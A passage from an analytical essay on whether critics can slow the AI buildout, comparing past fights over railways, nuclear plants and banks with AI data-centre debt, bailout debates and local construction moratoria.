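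Others blame government. The Heritage Foundation's *Competitive Nuclear Energy Investment* argues that federal, state and local authorities nearly regulated the nuclear industry out of existence in the 1970s and 1980s. The Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid* considers a rival explanation, that American utilities built too many different designs. But France built standardized reactors through a state company, and its costs still rose with each new class, so lack of standardization cannot be the only cause.

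But a competent regulator would have asked for changes to nuclear reactors even if nobody had been protesting. Designers had jumped from reactors of 200 megawatts or less to 1,000 megawatts with little operating experience in between, and engineers kept discovering new problems. In small-scale tests in 1970 and 1971, which differed from a real reactor in many ways, about 90% of the emergency cooling water escaped through the simulated leak without reaching the core.

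The utilities' list of reasons also makes opposition hard to see. Citizen opposition was not one of the Energy Information Administration's main categories, but Power Magazine's *A Brief History of Abandoned U.S. Nuclear Projects* gives it as a reason for cancelling two reactors at Vogtle in Georgia in 1974. Aksoy, Böse and colleagues object in *Beyond Aggregate Failure Rates* that the 45% figure hides how the wave of cancellations developed and the economic conditions behind it.

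Asking for each cause's separate share may be a mistake anyway, because delay and interest rates multiply each other. Suppose a utility has borrowed and spent $1 billion on a reactor when a lawsuit or a new safety rule holds it up for five years:

extra interest = $1 billion × ((1 + interest rate)⁵ − 1)

New bonds from a utility with a good credit rating paid 4.7% in 1965 and 13.4% in 1980. The delay costs about $260 million at the 1965 rate and about $880 million at the 1980 rate, so the same protest did more than three times as much damage in 1980 because interest rates had risen.

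Slower demand and expensive borrowing probably account for most of the fall in reactor orders. Critics made the surviving projects slower and more expensive and decided the outcome of a few, but they did not shut the industry down. The World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in the USA* counts more than 100 commercial reactors in service by 1990.

### Shoreham

The Shoreham nuclear plant on Long Island, New York, is the clearest case of critics defeating a plant after the owner had spent the money. The Long Island Lighting Company proposed it in 1965 at an estimated cost of $65–75 million. The New York State Comptroller's *Disposition of the Shoreham Nuclear Power Plant* (1996) puts the final cost at $5.6 billion, including $2 billion in interest and other costs of carrying the debt.

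Federal rules required an evacuation plan for the Shoreham nuclear plant. Suffolk County pulled out of the planning in 1983, and state and local officials argued that nobody could evacuate Long Island safely. The company went ahead with low-power tests in 1985, which made the plant radioactive. The Chernobyl disaster the next year increased public alarm, and a few months later the state legislature created an authority to close Shoreham and to take over the company if that would lower electric bills.

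In 1987 federal regulators stopped requiring state and local governments to take part in evacuation plans. The change might have saved the plant, but New York stepped up its opposition. In May 1988 the company agreed to give up Shoreham for $1 in return for rate increases that would restore its finances, the Los Angeles Times reported in *N.Y. A-Plant Is Abandoned Before Opening*. Many people had believed that regulators would license a finished plant whatever local governments thought. Regulators did grant Shoreham a full licence in April 1989, but the company had already promised never to use it.

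The critics got what they wanted, but they and other customers paid for it. Shoreham added an average of $424 to each household's electricity bills in 1994. Shareholders also lost money, because the state had already barred the company from charging customers for $1.4 billion of the cost, which it blamed on bad management.

The same tactic failed at Seabrook in New Hampshire. Police arrested more than 1,400 protesters there in 1977, and neighbouring Massachusetts later refused to take part in evacuation planning. The main owner went bankrupt in 1988, but the first reactor opened in 1990. In New York, the governor had something to offer the company because the state controlled its rates and was threatening to buy it. Massachusetts had no such hold over Seabrook's main owner.

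### Banks after 2008

By 2006 finance produced about 8% of American GDP, and every other industry depended on it for credit. When Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, lending fell sharply around the world. Congress authorized a $700 billion rescue within three weeks, and the Treasury put about $245 billion of it into banks.

Some critics of the banks wanted to break up the largest ones, while others wanted to leave them whole and make them safer. The second group won. In May 2010 the Senate voted 61 to 33 against limiting the size of banks, and in July, 22 months after Lehman's collapse, President Barack Obama signed the Dodd-Frank Act. The act created a consumer protection agency, brought most derivatives trading into the open and, through the Volcker rule, limited banks' speculation with their own money.

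Regulators also raised capital requirements. Capital is the part of a bank's funding that comes from its owners, and it absorbs losses first. A bank with $100 of loans and $5 of capital is insolvent once it loses more than $5, so more capital lets it survive larger losses. Among the large banks in the Federal Reserve's annual stress tests, the main measure of capital rose from 5.5% of risk-adjusted assets in early 2009 to more than 12% by 2016.

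In 2010 the banks' international lobby group, the Institute of International Finance, forecast that the planned banking rules would leave output in the United States, the euro area and Japan about 3% lower by 2015. A group of central banks and regulators put the loss at around 0.2% for each percentage point of extra capital, or perhaps 1% for an increase of several points. American unemployment fell from over 9% to 5% between 2010 and 2015. Nobody can know how the economy would have done without the rules, but governments adopted them despite a warning very like the ones AI companies' allies now give.

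Being too big to fail, if anything, brought banks more rules, because the Federal Reserve made the largest ones hold extra capital in proportion to the danger their failure would pose. Size gave banks more protection from being broken up, and JPMorgan Chase grew from about $2.2 trillion in assets at the end of 2008 to $4 trillion at the end of 2024.

Big banks may also have escaped prosecution. In 2012 HSBC admitted that it had failed to stop Mexican drug cartels from laundering money through its accounts. It paid $1.9 billion but faced no criminal trial. A few months later the attorney general, Eric Holder, told senators that the size of some banks made it "difficult for us to prosecute them", because charges might hurt the economy. He later insisted that no bank was too big to jail. But in 2016 Republican staff of a House committee published internal records showing that, out of concern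 for the financial system, his department's leaders had overruled prosecutors who wanted to charge HSBC. In this case fear of economic damage did restrain officials. A criminal charge might have destroyed the bank, whereas a capital rule only made it less profitable.

The rules weakened as public anger faded. In December 2014 Congress repealed a restriction on banks' derivatives trading in a few lines of a huge spending bill, using wording that Citigroup had helped draft. In 2018 Congress exempted many banks with assets between $50 billion and $250 billion from the strictest supervision. One of them, Silicon Valley Bank, failed in March 2023, and the Federal Reserve concluded in its own review that looser oversight was partly to blame. Regulators then proposed raising capital requirements for the largest banks by about 19%. The banks campaigned hard against the proposal with lobbying and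 television advertisements, and by September 2024 regulators had cut the proposed increase to 9%. In November 2025 regulators relaxed a separate limit on borrowing.

This pattern fits Culpepper's argument that business does best when voters are not watching. But the loosening was partial. The large banks still had far more capital in 2025 than in 2007, and the consumer agency still existed in law, though the Trump administration had tried to shrink it drastically.

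### The three industries compared

| | Railways | Nuclear power | Banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size relative to the economy | About 2.5% of GDP on average, 5–6% at the peak | Less than 0.9% of GDP | About 8% of GDP |
| What critics wanted | Lower and fairer rates | No plant nearby, safer plants or none at all | Break-up, or stricter rules |
| What changed | Federal control of maximum rates | Environmental review, stricter safety rules, 100 cancellations | More capital, new regulators, limits on trading |
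| Time taken | 33 years from the crash to effective regulation | About five years from the order boom to Calvert Cliffs | Under two years to the law, five more for some rules |
| Critics or economics? | Critics won the rules; finance stopped construction | Mostly economics, with critics adding delay and cost | The crash made reform possible; critics shaped it |

The size figures for railways and nuclear power measure investment, as the AI figures do, but those for banks measure the industry's total output.

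Critics sometimes succeeded through courts or voters without a crash. Dodd-Frank followed a crash, as Block's theory would predict. But the Calvert Cliffs ruling came in the middle of the nuclear boom, and Congress passed the Hepburn Act when the economy was growing strongly and railways were still expanding.

Three cases cannot prove much, especially when people remember the industries partly because governments eventually regulated them. Oil and gas would be a less encouraging example for critics, because the industry's allies in the Senate blocked a national limit on carbon emissions in 2010. All three cases are also American. Most debates about AI now include the argument that regulation would make the United States lose a race with a rival power, which hardly anyone said about regulating railway rates in 1906.

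AI companies are harder to wear down through delay than nuclear utilities were. Utilities needed a decade or more to build a reactor, so opponents had years in which a utility might run short of money. Companies are finishing AI data centres much faster, and most can use another site if they lose one. But AI chips lose value so quickly that leaving a finished building idle during a permit dispute is expensive even when interest rates are low.

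Slow rulemaking also hurts critics more now than it did in the railway age. A farmer who overpaid in 1890 could still benefit from lower rates in 1906, because the tracks and his farm were still there. People who want to prevent the release of a dangerous model gain little from a rule made afterwards, and nobody can recall a model once its developer has let the public download it. Even the bank reforms, by far the quickest general overhaul of the three, did not bring the Volcker rule fully into force until July 2015, five years after Congress passed it. That is longer than the time between ChatGPT's release and December 2026.

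## Does borrowing make the industry easier to pressure or likelier to be rescued?

Technology companies used to pay for data centres mostly out of profits, but by 2026 they and their partners were borrowing hundreds of billions of dollars. Debt could make the industry easier to pressure, because borrowers have to pay interest on fixed dates and a delayed data centre earns no money to cover it. But if enough banks, insurers and pension savers stand to lose money, the government may feel it has to rescue the industry, which would hurt the critics' cause.

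### Where the money comes from

According to Ramzanali, J.P. Morgan's analysts expect $5 trillion of investment in AI infrastructure over five years and think the industry would need $650 billion of revenue a year to justify it. In early 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each had annualized revenue of about $19 billion, though both were growing fast.

The largest companies still pay for much of the buildout from their own income, but they also sell bonds, which are loans that investors can trade. The company owes the money whatever happens to any one building, so buyers look at its overall profits. Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026) that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026. That equals about two-fifths of what Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend on capital projects,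 although some of the money may replace older debt.

In late November, the Bank of England warned about the amount of AI financing and also called it "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". The Bank thought this made trouble in one place more likely to spread.

Much of the complexity comes from special-purpose vehicles, which are separate companies, each set up to own one project. The vehicle borrows the construction money, a hyperscaler signs a long lease, and the rent repays the lenders. If the project fails, the lenders can take the campus, but they usually have no claim on the hyperscaler beyond the rent and any guarantees it gave. Meta has a similar arrangement in Louisiana and Texas, with other investors putting up 80% of the money.

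Private credit is a major reason AI debt is hard to track. Investment firms collect money from pension funds, insurers and other investors and lend it directly to companies on privately negotiated terms. The loans rarely trade, so outsiders struggle to learn how much AI debt there is or what it is worth.

The financing is circular when suppliers invest in their own customers. In November 2025 Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic and Microsoft up to $5 billion, while Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft, running on Nvidia's chips. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a developer, which spends it all on chips that cost $3 billion to make. The chipmaker reports $10 billion of sales, but in effect it has swapped $3 billion worth of chips for shares. If the developer fails, the chipmaker loses the value of the shares and a customer. A lawsuit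 or rule that hurts one developer therefore also hurts its suppliers and landlords, but that wider damage may make officials more reluctant to act.

### Following one loan

A data centre in Saline Township, Michigan, shows how the debt can reach people who have never heard of it. It is one of the campuses Oracle is developing, mainly for OpenAI. According to the blog Telecare Aware, the financing came to $16.3 billion. The bond manager PIMCO provided $10 billion of it through bonds. The developer, Related Digital, and the investment firm Blackstone put in $2 billion of equity, which earns a share of the profits and takes the first losses.

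The payments then go like this:

1. Oracle pays rent to the company that owns the campus.
2. That company pays interest to its bondholders.
3. PIMCO passes the interest on to its clients, who include pension funds and insurers. PIMCO itself belongs to the German insurer Allianz.
4. A life insurer that owns some of the bonds uses the interest to pay people who have bought annuities, contracts that provide a fixed income for life.

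The last step illustrates how insurers use such bonds and does not describe a known purchase. Suppose an insurer has $10 billion of assets and owes its policyholders $9.2 billion, which leaves a cushion of $800 million. If it owns $500 million of data-centre bonds and they lose 40% of their value, it loses a quarter of the cushion. If it owns $2 billion of them, the same fall would make it lose the whole cushion.

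Dayen (2026), in *The AI Bailout Could Be Baked Into the AI Bubble*, argues that a bailout mechanism already exists. Private credit firms own many AI-related assets, and their parent groups often own life insurers, which he calls dumping grounds for bad loans. If an insurer fails, state guaranty funds pay its policyholders. Those funds collect the money from the surviving insurers, and many states let the insurers deduct it from their taxes, so taxpayers would bear part of the loss without any vote in Congress. But states commonly cap the protection at around $250,000 for an annuity, and it doesn't cover the failed insurer's shareholders.

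### Project Jupiter

Project Jupiter, in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, is a good test of whether debt makes the industry easier for critics to pressure. The developers are BorderPlex Digital Assets and Stack, which is owned by the investment firm Blue Owl. They have talked of investing up to $165 billion in four buildings with a capacity of about 2.5 GW. Oracle will rent the campus and run AI systems there for OpenAI. The campus is to generate its own electricity from gas, which requires a new pipeline and an air-quality permit.

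On 24 September 2026 news broke that Oracle had sent the developer a notice of force majeure, citing possible delays in securing power. A force majeure clause excuses a company from a contractual obligation because of events outside its control. Peck (2026), in *The AI borrowing binge is back in the spotlight*, thought Oracle's troubles mattered well beyond New Mexico because AI investment was driving so much of the country's growth.

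Oracle's force majeure notice lets it pay the lower, development-stage rent for longer if the campus opens late, but Oracle was not trying to leave the project. BNN Bloomberg's *Oracle triggers ‘force majeure’ on data centre project over power delays* (2026) cites a person familiar with the matter as saying that Oracle cannot end the lease under any circumstances. Oracle must also secure the power and pay the costs of the debt. Blue Owl has about $3 billion of equity in the project, on which it earns 9% a year during development and expects about 11% after completion.

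If the rent follows those two rates, a year's delay would save Oracle about $60 million, or 2% of $3 billion. That is small next to the $28.5 billion Oracle had spent on capital projects in its latest quarter. Its shares fell by about 4% that day, which cost its shareholders far more than $60 million. Perhaps the notice protects Oracle in other ways, or its managers misjudged how investors would react.

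Investors had reason to be nervous. Oracle's free cash flow for the quarter was minus $5 billion, and one analyst said the company had "the most tenuous of cash positions" among the major hyperscalers (Wheatley, 2026, *Oracle issues 'force majeure' notice to developer of New Mexico data center*). Oracle insisted the project was on schedule.

### Opposition, permits and power

Local opposition, permit disputes and a missing gas supply all contributed to Oracle's problem, but not equally.

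Project Jupiter's opponents included community groups and state lawmakers. They objected to its projected 10.1 million tons of greenhouse gases a year, twice what Albuquerque emits (D'Ammassa, 2026, *Project Jupiter air permit hearing set for October in Sunland Park*). But the county's commissioners had voted for the project in 2025, so the opponents needed help from outside the county commission.

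The critics won only a 25-day delay in court. The state Supreme Court halted the air-permit process on 23 August (Davis 2026, *Project Jupiter air quality permit process paused*). The state attorney general, Raúl Torrez, then backed the petitions against the project's permits (Salas 2026, *NM attorney general files support for petitions challenging Project Jupiter*). On 17 September, a week before Oracle's notice became public, the court unanimously lifted the halt and rejected an environmental group's challenge (Salas 2026, *NM Supreme Court lifts stay on Project Jupiter permit*).

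The pipeline was a bigger obstacle, because even with an air permit the power plant can't run without gas. Part of the route crosses state trust land managed by an elected commissioner, Stephanie Garcia Richard, who refused permission in March and again on 15 July, citing water use and emissions. The pipeline company then moved the pipeline's opening date from 15 August 2026 to 1 February 2027, according to Stan (2026), in *Pipeline for $165 Billion Oracle Data Center Delayed to Next Year*.

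Garcia Richard is an outside critic herself, and her reasons were largely the same as the opponents'. But she could stop the pipeline only because the state owned land on its route. If the whole route had crossed private land, the same protests might have achieved much less.

The opponents probably did change the design. Oracle had planned gas turbines and diesel generators, but after the March refusal it switched to fuel cells, which turn gas into electricity through a chemical reaction. Oracle said this would cut emissions by about 92%, according to ConstructConnect's *Oracle Drops Gas-Turbine Plan for Its Massive Project Jupiter*. That figure presumably covers local air pollutants, since the forecast for greenhouse gases was still 10.1 million tons in July. Fuel cells also need the pipeline, so the switch did not get around Garcia Richard's refusal. It was more likely an attempt to win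 over people who objected to the pollution, possibly including her.

In *We've Overhauled Project Jupiter's Power Plan* (2026), Oracle's Julia Robin acknowledged to residents that people were asking why they should believe a company whose story had changed. In *Oracle's New Mexico data center reportedly hits cost overruns*, Hess (2026) blamed the overruns on local concerns about energy.

By late 2026 the critics had therefore won better conditions and some delay, but they had not stopped the project. They may not have delayed its opening, because the campus was due to open in 2028 and gas might still arrive in time. In November, Gentin (2026) reported in *State, developers ask to delay public hearing on Project Jupiter* that finished buildings were standing without power. The developers had joined the state in asking to postpone the air-permit hearing, the first time they had wanted to slow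 that process.

### What a year's delay costs

Suppose a campus costs $10 billion, not counting chips. The owner puts in $2 billion and borrows $8 billion at 7%. The tenant buys $20 billion of chips that last five years, so the chips lose $4 billion of value a year whether or not anybody uses them.

cost of a year's delay = amount borrowed so far × interest rate + value lost on idle chips

| When the delay happens | Borrowed so far | Interest | Loss on idle chips | Total |
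|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before construction | $0.5 billion | $35 million | None | $35 million |
| Half built | $4 billion | $280 million | None | $280 million |
| Finished, with the chips in use elsewhere | $8 billion | $560 million | None | $560 million |
| Finished, with the chips waiting | $8 billion | $560 million | $4 billion | $4.56 billion |

The interest on a finished campus comes to 28% of the owner's $2 billion. An owner that had paid cash would also lose from the delay, because it could have earned a return on the money elsewhere, but it would owe no payments. When the owner has borrowed, part of the loss is a payment due on a set date, which is dangerous mainly for companies short of cash.

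A delay can also raise the cost of later loans. If lenders decide the company's projects are risky and charge one percentage point more on the next five campuses of this size, the company pays an extra $400 million a year. Critics who delay one campus could therefore hurt the company more through its other borrowing than at the site itself. Duprey (2026) reports in *Oracle Declares Force Majeure on $165 Billion Project Jupiter Data Center* that the project's debt was already trading below face value when the notice became public. Investors who buy a loan at a discount earn more than its original interest rate, and new lenders will want a similar return.

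Banks arranged a loan of about $18 billion for Project Jupiter in late 2025. At an assumed 6.5%, interest on the full amount would be about $1.2 billion a year, roughly twenty times the rent Oracle's notice might save. Oracle has to cover the interest even if the campus has no power and OpenAI is not yet paying to use it.

Hoffman (2026), in *AI's financial Jenga towers start to wobble*, describes a patchwork of loans, insurance policies and payments due when a project reaches a milestone. If one of these goes wrong, financial backers and insurers may also lose money.

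### Which companies feel the pressure

Lenders became more cautious in autumn 2026. AI companies worldwide issued $113 billion of debt in June but only $23 billion in September, according to Parekh (2026), in *The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers*. A few giant bond sales can swing a monthly total, but other reports also described lenders pulling back. Mills (2026), in *Banks are pulling back as AI's massive debt pile disconnects*, found financiers doubting that all the spending could pay off. Parekh also cites the Financial Times, which listed public backlash among the causes of the strain, alongside project delays and shaky investor confidence.

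The pressure fell mainly on Oracle, the investment group SoftBank and the "neoclouds", smaller companies that rent out AI chips. None of the four biggest spenders cut its plans for lack of money. If critics make borrowing expensive, the companies with the most cash can take customers from those that depend on debt. The industry might then build somewhat less, but it would also be more concentrated in companies that lenders can hardly influence.

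A refusal by one lender may also just move the loan to another. Telecare Aware says that PIMCO lent to the Saline Township project because American banks had refused. If that is right, pressure on banks can push AI debt towards funds and insurers, which usually face less scrutiny from bank supervisors and hold ordinary people's savings.

Lenders and most critics also want different things. Before releasing any money, a lender might require a developer to have its permits and gas supply, which would give local opponents more influence early on. But the lender has little reason to care which models the tenant trains, unless a model could bring lawsuits large enough to threaten the tenant's ability to pay rent. Critics who work through lenders can therefore mostly affect how much companies build.

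### The "backstop" and the requests for help

OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, spoke of a federal "backstop" at a conference on 5 November 2025. A government guarantee would have made lenders willing to accept lower interest, because taxpayers would have covered their losses. The Open Markets Institute notes that she cited AI's importance to the economy and the need to stay ahead of China. Within hours she wrote that the word "backstop" had "muddied the point". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the next day that the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres.

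Sacks, who was still at the White House, also ruled out a federal bailout that day, reasoning that the country had several leading developers and that if one failed, others would take its place. That is a strong argument against rescuing a single company, but it does not apply to a crash that hits all of them. He warned of such a crash later that month, saying that a reversal would risk recession.

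OpenAI had already asked the White House for another form of help. In a letter on 27 October 2025, it proposed extending a 35% tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres, server makers and electricity grid equipment. It also suggested grants, loans and guarantees for manufacturers. Altman later said that support for American manufacturing was different from a guarantee for OpenAI.

The tax credit could have been worth far more than most loans. On a $10 billion data centre, it would have cut taxes by $3.5 billion. If it had applied to all of the $581 billion that Goldman expects companies to invest in AI in the United States in 2026, it would have cost about $200 billion in one year, not far below what the Treasury put into banks after 2008. The real cost would have depended on which spending qualified.

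The Open Markets Institute uses the legal scholar Cheryl Block's distinction between overt and covert bailouts. In an overt bailout, the government buys shares or guarantees loans, while in a covert one it excuses companies from taxes or other legal obligations. Covert help attracts less attention, and companies can ask for it long before a crisis.

### What the government has given, and what people only fear

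The federal government was supporting the buildout well before anyone needed a rescue.

| Status | Support |
|---|---|
| Given | A 2025 tax law lets companies deduct the full cost of equipment, including chips, in the first year |
| Given | A $1 billion loan to restart a nuclear reactor that will supply Microsoft |
| Given | $8.9 billion for about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025 |
| Authorized | A presidential order of July 2025 told the Commerce Department to arrange loans, guarantees, grants or tax incentives for large data-centre projects |
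| Requested, but not granted by the end of 2025 | A 35% tax credit for data centres |
| Feared | Emergency loans, guarantees or share purchases after a crash |

Any business that buys equipment can take the tax deduction, which mainly affects when the business saves on tax. At a 21% tax rate, a company that deducts $10 billion of chips at once saves $2.1 billion immediately. If it had to spread the deduction evenly over five years, it would save the same total, but later. At 7% interest, getting the money early is worth about $260 million. That would matter to a company with falling free cash flow, but it is too small to count as a rescue.

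None of the support given so far is a general promise to cover lenders' losses. The presidential order comes closest because it allows guarantees for individual projects, which would protect their lenders even if the tenant failed. The order is also evidence that the administration had accepted backing data-centre debt in principle months before Friar was widely criticised for saying "backstop".

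The government has the most bargaining power over subsidized companies before they receive the money, so critics who want conditions on federal support should ask for them before the government signs an agreement.

### Would wide losses force a rescue?

About 60% of Americans own shares, and eight technology companies made up 36% of the value of the S&P 500 in March 2026, according to the Open Markets Institute. Many voters would therefore lose money in an AI crash, and they would complain to politicians.

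But widespread losses have not always led to a rescue. After the dot-com crash, Ramzanali notes, seven in ten retirement accounts lost at least a fifth of their value, and 4,800 internet companies had disappeared by mid-2003. The government let those companies fail. In a smaller example from July 2026, Situational Awareness, a hedge fund worth $45 billion at its peak, lost 67% in a month on AI investments. Dayen recounts that it sold nearly all its shares to the trading firm Citadel Securities. Private buyers and the fund's own investors dealt with the damage, and the American economy still grew strongly that quarter.

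Debt makes a rescue more likely when the lenders cannot absorb the loss. A bank or insurer that fails may bring down others that lent to it, and frightened lenders then stop lending to businesses that have nothing to do with AI. The Open Markets Institute argues that a technology company's collapse, unlike a bank's, would not spread in this way. This is persuasive for a developer like OpenAI, whose customers could switch to another model, but less so for the insurers and credit funds that finance the data centres. Nobody outside those firms knows exactly how much AI debt they hold.

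Any rescue may go to the creditors first. Officials could protect the people who lent to OpenAI or Oracle projects and still say truthfully that they had given the companies nothing. The AI companies would still benefit, because lenders who had been spared losses would be more willing to lend again.

### Refusing a rescue or setting its terms

On 20 November 2026 the Revolving Door Project, a campaign group that investigates corporate influence on government, called on Democrats to rule out public money for the industry in advance and under any circumstances. In *RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout* (2026) it said financial markets increasingly seemed to be buckling. An early refusal is appealing partly because lenders who expect no rescue will charge risky projects more now, so companies will build less that might later need rescuing.

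The Open Markets Institute also opposes a bailout. It expects companies to plead that they are too important to fail and that they were sound businesses hit by an outside shock. It argues that AI is neither strategically important nor vital to the economy, and that other policies would deal better with the effects of a crash. The claim that AI isn't strategically important is hard to defend at the end of 2026, when AI systems are finding new ways to break into software and doing a growing share of scientific research. But the case against a bailout doesn't depend on that claim, because a technology can be vital even if any particular company that sells it is replaceable, as Sacks himself pointed out. The data centres would also survive a bankruptcy, and a new owner could run them with less debt.

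Ramzanali would rescue neither the AI companies nor the lenders, and would help people directly instead. He wants more generous unemployment insurance, a public jobs programme for digital work, continued funding for AI research, and prosecution of any fraud. His fallback is to give relief in return for publicly owned shares.

One objection to an absolute refusal to rescue the industry is that nobody may believe it. The politicians who make the promise cannot bind a later Congress, and they may abandon it themselves when unemployment is rising and insurers are failing. Lenders who expect a rescue will keep lending at low interest rates. A refusal that is abandoned in a crisis could also leave the public worse off than a plan for a conditional rescue, because Congress would have no terms of its own when the companies' lawyers arrived with theirs.

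Planning a conditional rescue tells lenders that a rescue is possible, which encourages the borrowing that might make one necessary. Congress could reduce this problem by deciding beforehand that shareholders lose everything and lenders take a large loss before the government spends any public money. It could also name the activities it would keep running, such as cloud services that hospitals use, and leave the rest to the bankruptcy courts.

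Critics of AI itself must also choose between opposing any rescue and seeking strong conditions on one. Refusing a rescue would probably shrink the industry more, whereas strong conditions might change which models companies release. People who mainly object to data centres should prefer refusal. A conditional rescue may be more useful to AI safety advocates if they can get their conditions into the law, but they would be competing with everyone else who wanted something from the same bill.

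### Would public ownership help regulators?

Some proposals would give the public shares in AI companies even without a crash. In April 2026, OpenAI itself suggested a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI's growth. The idea attracts people who think the public should share in the profits, but it also gives the government a reason to protect those profits.

When the government owns part of a company it regulates, the conflict of interest is more political than budgetary. Suppose it owns 10% of a company worth $1 trillion, and a safety rule would reduce the company's value by 5%. The public stake would lose $5 billion, which is less than a thousandth of annual federal spending. But an administration that had boasted about the investment would be reluctant to announce a rule that cut its value. If millions of citizens received payments from a public fund, they might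 also come to oppose rules that reduced those payments.

The chip export controls show that this can happen even when the government owns no shares. Once the government agreed to take a percentage of Nvidia's revenue from China, it earned money from sales it had earlier restricted for security reasons. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar problem because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and Congress eventually split it in two.

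But government ownership has not always weakened regulation. The US government owned most of General Motors after its bankruptcy in 2009 and still held a large stake in 2011, when it announced fuel-economy standards that would roughly double the average for new cars by 2025. General Motors supported the plan, perhaps partly out of gratitude or dependence, but so did carmakers that had received no rescue. The Treasury managed the shares while other agencies wrote the fuel rules, and any public stake in AI would need the same separation.

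Owning shares does not necessarily give the government control. In the Intel deal it agreed to vote with the company's board on most matters, so it got a financial interest without much say in what Intel does. A rescue loan could give it more say. The contract could require outside testing before the borrower releases a new model, or let inspectors into its data centres, and the government could demand its money back if the company refused. Those powers would end when the company repaid the loan, and they would never apply to companies that had not needed one, including those with the most cash. Congress would still have to pass a law to cover the whole industry.

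## Have local bans and pauses reduced what gets built?

By autumn 2026, hundreds of towns and counties and a few states had paused or banned new data centres without waiting for Congress, but companies still expected to open far more capacity in 2027 than in 2026. The restrictions have stopped some projects and delayed a few big ones. But most of the serious projects in restricted areas look likely to open on time, because local pauses often don't affect projects that are already well advanced. The outlook for 2028 is less certain.

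### A year of moratoria

The best-documented count is *Moratorium Nation* (2026) by Bommarito, a legal researcher affiliated with Stanford. It lists at least 222 local moratoria in 30 states by April 2026. About 207 covered data centres, and the rest covered projects such as battery storage and solar farms. Local governments adopted 59 of them in 2025 and 130 in the first four months of 2026. Ohio had 35, Michigan 34 and Georgia 24. The most common reason officials gave was that their zoning rules had no category for data centres. A hyperscale data centre uses as much electricity as heavy industry but may employ only 50 to 150 people once it opens.

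AI agents searched council websites, meeting agendas and news archives in every state for moratoria and collected about 4,400 documents. Language models sorted these and extracted the details, and Bommarito's project then reviewed the records by hand. Each local decision counts once, however many documents mention it. The survey probably missed some moratoria, because those in small townships that don't put their minutes online are nearly impossible to find, according to the project's *Methodology* page. But the accompanying website, *Moratorium Nation* (2026), lists only 148 of the 222 as active, with 24 pending or proposed and 50 replaced, expired or rescinded.

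Most moratoria are short. The median was 365 days among those for which Bommarito could find a stated length. Mason, Michigan, lifted a 90-day moratorium after less than five weeks because it had already adopted new zoning rules. DeKalb County, Georgia, began a 100-day pause in July 2025 and has extended it several times. Extensions are legally risky because courts expect a government to use the time to study the problem and write rules. Bommarito thinks a place that goes beyond 12 to 18 months without much progress on either is increasingly open to a constitutional challenge. But GatherGov, which collects records of local meetings, thinks many so-called moratoria are starting to look like permanent bans.

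The biggest wave of moratoria came after the April survey. *The $10 trillion AI buildout so far isn't stopping* (Davis and Olson, 2026) reports 173 new moratoria in June 2026, up from eight in June 2025, based on Bommarito's updated data. By August, most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction, according to *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026).

Published totals for later in the year vary a lot. McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026) gives more than 100 local bans or restrictions as of August. Davis and Olson give more than 300 moratoria at the end of October, while ABC 10 News San Diego's *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026) gives nearly 500 moratoria and bans at the start of October. Some counts probably omit expired pauses or include proposals. None measures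 how much construction the restrictions prevent, because a township that has never received an application counts the same as a county with three planned campuses.

### New York's order

On 14 July 2026 New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed Executive Order 62, the first statewide moratorium on hyperscale data centres. The law firm Foley & Lardner explains that the order stops the state's Department of Environmental Conservation from issuing discretionary permits (those it has some freedom to refuse) for any data centre able to use 50 megawatts or more. The pause lasts until another department finishes studying how data centres affect the grid, water supply, air quality and nearby communities. Hochul expects this to take about a year, but the order sets no deadline.

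The order exempts data centres used mainly for manufacturing, medical care, education or certain kinds of research. It also doesn't affect projects whose applications the department had accepted as complete before 14 July. It doesn't cover local permits, so a developer that needs only zoning approval and a building permit can still go ahead. The legislature had already passed a stricter bill, with a threshold of 20 megawatts, separate electricity and water rates for large data centres and compulsory public hearings. Hochul had not signed it when she issued her order.

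Davis and Olson report that SemiAnalysis estimates the order has delayed nearly 1 GW of data centres, about a twelfth of the almost 12 GW that developers had asked to connect to New York's grid by May. Hochul's stated aim was to regulate data centres, not to keep them out permanently. *How to Use Your Community's Data Center Moratorium* (Jackson and Bernard, 2026) quotes her promise of "a nation-leading regulatory framework" once the study ends. The order also directed the state's development agency to write guidance within 60 days for communities that want developers to pay for things like child care or better infrastructure.

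Other states have mostly proposed moratoria without adopting them. By August, legislators in at least 15 states had introduced moratorium bills, according to McGuireWoods. The Rockefeller Institute's *Updates on the Cloud* lists proposed moratoria that would run until June 2027 in South Dakota and until 2030 in Vermont. Maine's legislature passed a statewide ban, but the governor vetoed it in April.

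Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act on 25 March 2026. Their moratorium would end only when the country had met certain conditions. *Resolved*, a briefing for debaters, points out that such conditions can go unmet for decades, as with California's ban on new nuclear plants, which lasts until the federal government has a way to dispose of their waste. Some leading House Democrats called for a national moratorium after their party won both chambers in November 2026, but President Trump could veto it.

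### Checking one project at a time

In September 2026, SemiAnalysis checked which projects local restrictions cover and what each project still needs. *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026) reports that roughly 20 GW of capacity was in places with restrictions, and only 1.5 GW of it, or 7.5%, faced a delay. By mid-October the estimate had risen to 2.3 GW out of 21 GW, or 11%, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. Those figures leave out a freeze on some state permits in Texas.

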